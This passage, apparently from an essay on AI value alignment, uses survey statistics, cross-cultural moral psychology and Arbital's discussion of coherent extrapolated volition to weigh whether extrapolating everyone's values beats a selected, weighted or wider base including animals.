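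Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. If one of the ten groups has half the total influence, group bias contributes 2.5, about as much as it would with three or four equally weighted groups.

### A quarter of a million answers worth fewer than ten

People can easily mistake a large base for a varied one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys that estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They could check the estimates against a count of doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

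| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, a week of answers to the Facebook survey was about as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its organisers recruited active Facebook users and didn't correct for education. In one week in March, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely than others to be vaccinated. The missing education correction can't fully explain the error, because the Census survey corrected for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that both large surveys also reached too few rural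 people and had the wrong mix of political views.

Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. In one wave, only 21 respondents were from this group, but leaving them out would have increased the error by half a point. Surveying more Facebook users would not have made up for their absence.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a result from India similar to the American one, in which a survey with a median of 25,000 responses estimated first doses less accurately than one with 2,700.

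### Why size did not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains such failures with an exact formula. If n people out of a population of N respond, and s is the standard deviation of answers in the whole population, then

error of the survey's average = d × √((N − n)/n) × s

Here d is the "data defect correlation", the correlation across the whole population between whether a person responds and what they answer. It is zero if respondents' average answer is the same as everyone else's.

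The derivation assigns each person a 1 if they respond and a 0 if they don't. The difference between the survey's average and the population's equals the covariance between these numbers and people's answers, divided by the fraction who respond. Writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations gives the formula. This is only algebra, so the formula holds for any survey in which people report their answers correctly.

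In a random sample from a population of N people, d is typically about 1/√N, which cancels the effect of the population's size. Meng compares such a sample to a spoonful of well-stirred soup, which is enough to judge the flavour however big the pot is. If people's answers affect whether they respond, d doesn't shrink as the population grows. The error then depends on the fraction of the population that responds, not the number of respondents.

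Meng used a large study of the 2016 US election to estimate a d of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a d this small, if 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) answered, the formula gives an error of 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 would be equally accurate.

For a base of 1,000 people out of 8 billion, the square root is about 2,800, so a d of 0.0001 moves the average by 0.28 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's answers is 10 points, that is a bias of nearly 3 points. A worldwide lottery for the 1,000 places would typically miss humanity's average by only about a third of a point. So if the standard is humanity's extrapolated volition, a lottery gets almost as close as extrapolating everyone, at least where averaging is the right way to combine people's values. Fairness could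 still be a reason to include everyone, since a lottery leaves nearly everybody without a say.

### Patterns found in nearly every country

Variety can only remove errors that vary. To find candidates for human-wide bias, we can look for patterns that turn up wherever researchers ask.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody sacrifices one person:

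- **Switch:** diverting the trolley onto another track kills one worker there.
- **Loop:** diverting it also kills one worker, and his body is what stops the trolley from reaching the five.
- **Footbridge:** somebody has to push a large man in front of the trolley to stop it.

On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages and the size of the drop from Loop to Footbridge varied a lot. Adding countries to a base would therefore average out some differences in how acceptable people find each sacrifice, but it would not change the order.

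People were more willing to endorse a sacrifice in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to distrust someone who endorses such sacrifices, and losing friends is worse where they are hard to replace. If that is right, some of the variation between countries reflects social pressure, which extrapolation might remove before anyone takes an average.

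The sample is less varied than you might expect from 42 countries. People volunteered through a website that had gone viral, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. If such people share a leaning, it would appear in every country and look universal.

There is similar evidence about risk. Under expected utility theory, people should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used hypothetical choices to show that people don't do this. For example, people give extra weight to certainty and to small probabilities, so going from 1% to 2% seems like a bigger step than going from 51% to 52%. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries.

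The pooled results matched the original for 94% of the choices, although most effects were weaker. Kahneman and Tversky based their argument on 13 comparisons between pairs of choices, and 12 of these replicated in the pooled data. Ten replicated in every country. The other three tested whether people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses.

These are patterns in averages, and many individuals don't fit them. About 47% of choices agreed with Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory and conflicted with expected utility theory. Every country has people who choose differently, but choosing a more varied set of countries wouldn't add more of them.

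### Is a universal pattern a mistake?

The choices about risk are errors only if people ought to follow expected utility theory. Someone who takes a smaller, certain sum might know how much they would regret gambling and losing. If so, an AI that "corrected" this preference would override something the person cares about.

If the standard is humanity's extrapolated volition, we need to know whether people would keep the pattern on reflection. Ruggeri and colleagues provide a little evidence, because they asked participants whether they knew about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Those who knew about it made almost the same choices as those who didn't, with small differences in two of the 13 comparisons. But people can have heard of loss aversion without knowing all the arguments about it, so we can infer little from this about what extrapolation would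 do.

If the standard is a moral truth independent of what people want, the agreement doesn't show that the shared judgment is correct. Awad and colleagues attribute people's ranking of the three trolley dilemmas to basic cognitive processes, but such processes could produce either correct or mistaken judgments.

Footbridge, unlike Switch, uses the man's death as a means of saving the others and requires physical force. Many philosophers think that using a person as a means matters morally, but physical force by itself seems harder to defend as a moral difference. Loop arguably uses someone as a means but doesn't involve force. Support drops by 9 points from Switch to Loop and by 21 from Loop to Footbridge. More of the reluctance therefore seems to come with physical force, so it is reasonable to suspect squeamishness about killing with one's own hands. The comparison isn't clean, though,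 because people disagree about whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen.

If a pattern is part of the standard, it adds nothing to H in the formula, and a wide enough base can get as close to the standard as we like. If the pattern is a mistake of 2 points, the squared error stays at 4 or more, however wide the base is. Surveying more countries can show that a pattern is universal, but not whether it is part of the standard or a mistake.

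### Errors of a whole era

In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who love glorious deaths in battle build a superintelligence. Other peoples of the time may have shared that love. If all the Greeks' neighbours had admired warriors as much, a base of everyone then alive would have contained the same mistake. Living people all belong to one era, so if moral errors vary between eras, a base of living people includes the full error of its own era, just as a base of engineers includes the full bias of engineers.

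We could widen the base by including the dead. Arbital considers their extrapolated volitions less likely to be alien than those of other beings it leaves out, but it includes only living people because they are the ones taking part in politics. Including the dead would also move the average further from the standard if they made the same moral mistakes as we do, only larger ones, such as the Greeks' admiration for glorious death.

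Although future people might be better advisers, Arbital argues that we can't just have an AI predict what civilisations will think in a thousand years. The AI would influence what they come to think. If it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains.

Arbital's remedy for an era's mistakes is therefore to extrapolate people's values rather than to widen the base. The Greeks could not have named the values we now hold, but they could have asked an AI to extrapolate their own. Whether this removes an error shared by the whole era depends on how reflection affects shared bias, which is much less certain than the effect of averaging.

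### Neglect of other animals

Every base considered so far consists of humans. Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that this makes even CEV's base of all living people too narrow. If an AI extrapolated only the values of its developer's chief executive, or only those of men, everyone else's interests would count only as far as the chief executive, or men, turned out to care about them. Those included might care a great deal after enough reflection, but most of us wouldn't accept the risk. Animals are in the same position when the base includes only humans.

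Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals than it would be for women if the base were all men. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and other animals are further from us than we are from each other. Humans also already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. Moret accepts that nobody knows what extrapolation would do to these attitudes. But a future AI might spread wild animals to other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, so even a modest chance of continued neglect could matter enormously.

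If people everywhere care too little about animals, no mixture of human groups will correct that bias. Moret proposes extrapolating the values of all sentient beings, including future ones once they exist. A bias shared by all humans would then be the bias of one species among many, and the values of other species could offset it.

Including other animals could also go badly, because humans would have very little influence if every individual had equal weight. Arbital describes a scenario in which the other animals outvote us and choose a future where they rule as "God-Emperors" over suffering animals. Arbital also raises the concern that including mammals could make a mistake permanent. Against this, Moret argues that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough reason to include a being, but that argument doesn't address the danger of being outvoted.

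Because CEV is not a simple average, human neglect might also do less damage than the formula implies. According to Arbital, few people would probably get much out of hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly objected could be decisive. That would protect animals from cruelty that nobody much wants, but it might not protect them from suffering that is a side effect of something a majority strongly wants.

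### When adding a group makes things worse

Widening the base helps on average, but a particular addition can increase the bias. Suppose a group has a total bias of 3, and we add a group of equal size and weight with a bias of b. Both groups are large enough that idiosyncrasies have averaged out. The combined bias is (3 + b)/2, which is closer to zero than 3 only if b lies between −9 and 3.

| Bias of the added group | Combined bias | Effect |
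|---|---|---|
| −12 | −4.5 | Worse |
| −9 | −3 | No change in size |
| −3 | 0 | Cancels completely |
| 1 | 2 | Better |
| 3 | 3 | No change |
| 7 | 5 | Worse |

Adding a group that is more biased than the original can reduce the combined bias if the two groups err in opposite directions. For example, adding a group with a bias of −8 reduces the combined bias to −2.5, even though that group is much worse on its own. Adding a group with a bias of 4, which is only slightly worse than the original, makes the result worse because both groups err in the same direction.

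If the groups are small, a group with a slightly larger bias in the same direction can still be worth adding, because its members also help average out idiosyncrasy. For two groups of ten with σ = 10, the acceptable range for the added group's bias widens to between about −10.5 and 4.5.

If ten equally weighted groups have an average bias of 3, adding an eleventh reduces the size of that bias when the new group's own bias is between −63 and 3. As the base becomes more varied, there is therefore no longer a realistic danger that a new group's opposite bias will overshoot and leave the average worse than before. A group that errs further in the same direction can still make the average worse, but by less than it would with a smaller base.

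Adding a second group is less likely to reduce the error when humans share a bias in the same direction as the original group's. Suppose the original group has a bias of 3 and is averaged with another group chosen at random, and that group biases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. With no human-wide bias, the addition reduces the error about 84% of the time, and the average squared error falls from 9 to 4.5. With a human-wide bias of 2 in the same direction, it reduces the error only 63% of the time, and the average squared error falls only to 8.5.

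### The case for a selected base

Some groups may be closer to the standard than humanity is. In the first table's example, humanity as a whole misses by 2 points. On the same bell curve, about 41% of large groups miss by less, because their group bias partly offsets the human-wide bias. If we could identify such a group, extrapolating its values alone would be better than extrapolating everyone's.

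This argument depends on what counts as correct. If what humanity would want is correct by definition, no group can do better than humanity at finding it. Even then, the person who proposed extrapolating science Nobel laureates pointed out that collecting detailed information about billions of brains might be impossible, and that some people would refuse to take part. A careful extrapolation of a few people might then reflect humanity better than a badly flawed extrapolation of everyone.

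The same writer saw good starting values as insurance against imperfect extrapolation. Perfect extrapolation might bring everybody to the same place, but the programmers may not achieve it. Suppose the laureates start 5 points from the standard and humanity starts 15 points away. If extrapolation removes 90% of every error, they end up 0.5 and 1.5 points away, and the choice of base hardly matters. If it removes only 10%, they end up 4.5 and 13.5 points away. Someone who believes the laureates have such an advantage may think that leaving people out of the initial process matters little compared with all the joy and suffering at stake.

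Arbital's selfish majority scenario is more extreme, because 90% of humanity would accept the enslavement of artificial people even after extrapolation. The usual reasons for including everyone are much weaker in this case. Fairness to the 90% conflicts with fairness to the slaves. The project owes the 90% nothing for their support, because the scenario assumes they gave none. The contributors also can't defer to the majority as wiser, since they don't consider it wiser. Even a procedure that counts strong minority preferences doesn't help, because the majority would enjoy being masters so much that their preferences would outweigh the objections.

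A much smaller number of malicious people could also do great harm under the wrong procedure. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an argument by Thomas Cederborg about a way of combining people's values in which representatives bargain over the future, and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The malicious 1% can therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell.

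A small base doesn't reliably avoid this. A random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, who would then make up at least a tenth of the base. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding bargaining that starts from a random dictator, which removes this threat without excluding anyone.

### Nobody knows beforehand which group is better

Even if some groups are better than humanity, people may not be able to identify them. In the example where 41% of groups are better, those groups have an average squared error of about 1.3, compared with about 21 for the worse groups and 4 for humanity. Someone choosing a group would have to pick a better one about 86% of the time to match a base of everyone. Choosing at random gives an expected squared error of 13.

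Choosing Nobel laureates may not be much better than choosing people blindly. The prizes reward scientific achievement, and critics of the laureate proposal doubted that it has much to do with moral character. Selecting for intelligence may also add little, because extrapolation is supposed to make everyone more knowledgeable and better at reasoning anyway.

Designers who choose the group will also find it hard to keep their own bias out of the choice. Suppose they favour giving 11% to strangers, when the correct answer is 20%, and they look for the group with the wisest views on the question. If one group favours 12% and another 19%, the designers will probably find the first more sensible. They can choose in good faith and still end up with a base that shares their mistake.

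This applies to the selfish majority too. If the contributors are right about themselves and everyone else, they have good reason to keep control from the 90%. But another group, like the extremist programmers, could make the same argument and claim to be the decent minority. Arbital therefore keeps everyone in the base and gives the contributors only a veto.

Preferring a small, trusted team on grounds of safety makes sense only if one expects its extrapolated volition to differ from humanity's and to be better, and that expectation needs evidence. Some people favour such a team because they expect its members to care about everybody, which would make its extrapolated volition much like humanity's. If the two were nearly the same, the team would hardly be safer.

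A compromise is to include everyone but give a selected group extra weight. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining data, and the same can work for values. Suppose we can select groups whose own bias cancels the human-wide bias of 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Extrapolating such a group alone gives an expected squared error of 4, the same as extrapolating everyone. Weighting the group and humanity equally reduces it to 2. But if the selection is no better than chance, giving the group half the weight raises the error from 4 to 6.25.

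Choosing the weights would require knowing how good the selection is, but moral questions have no equivalent of the CDC's count of doses to check it against.
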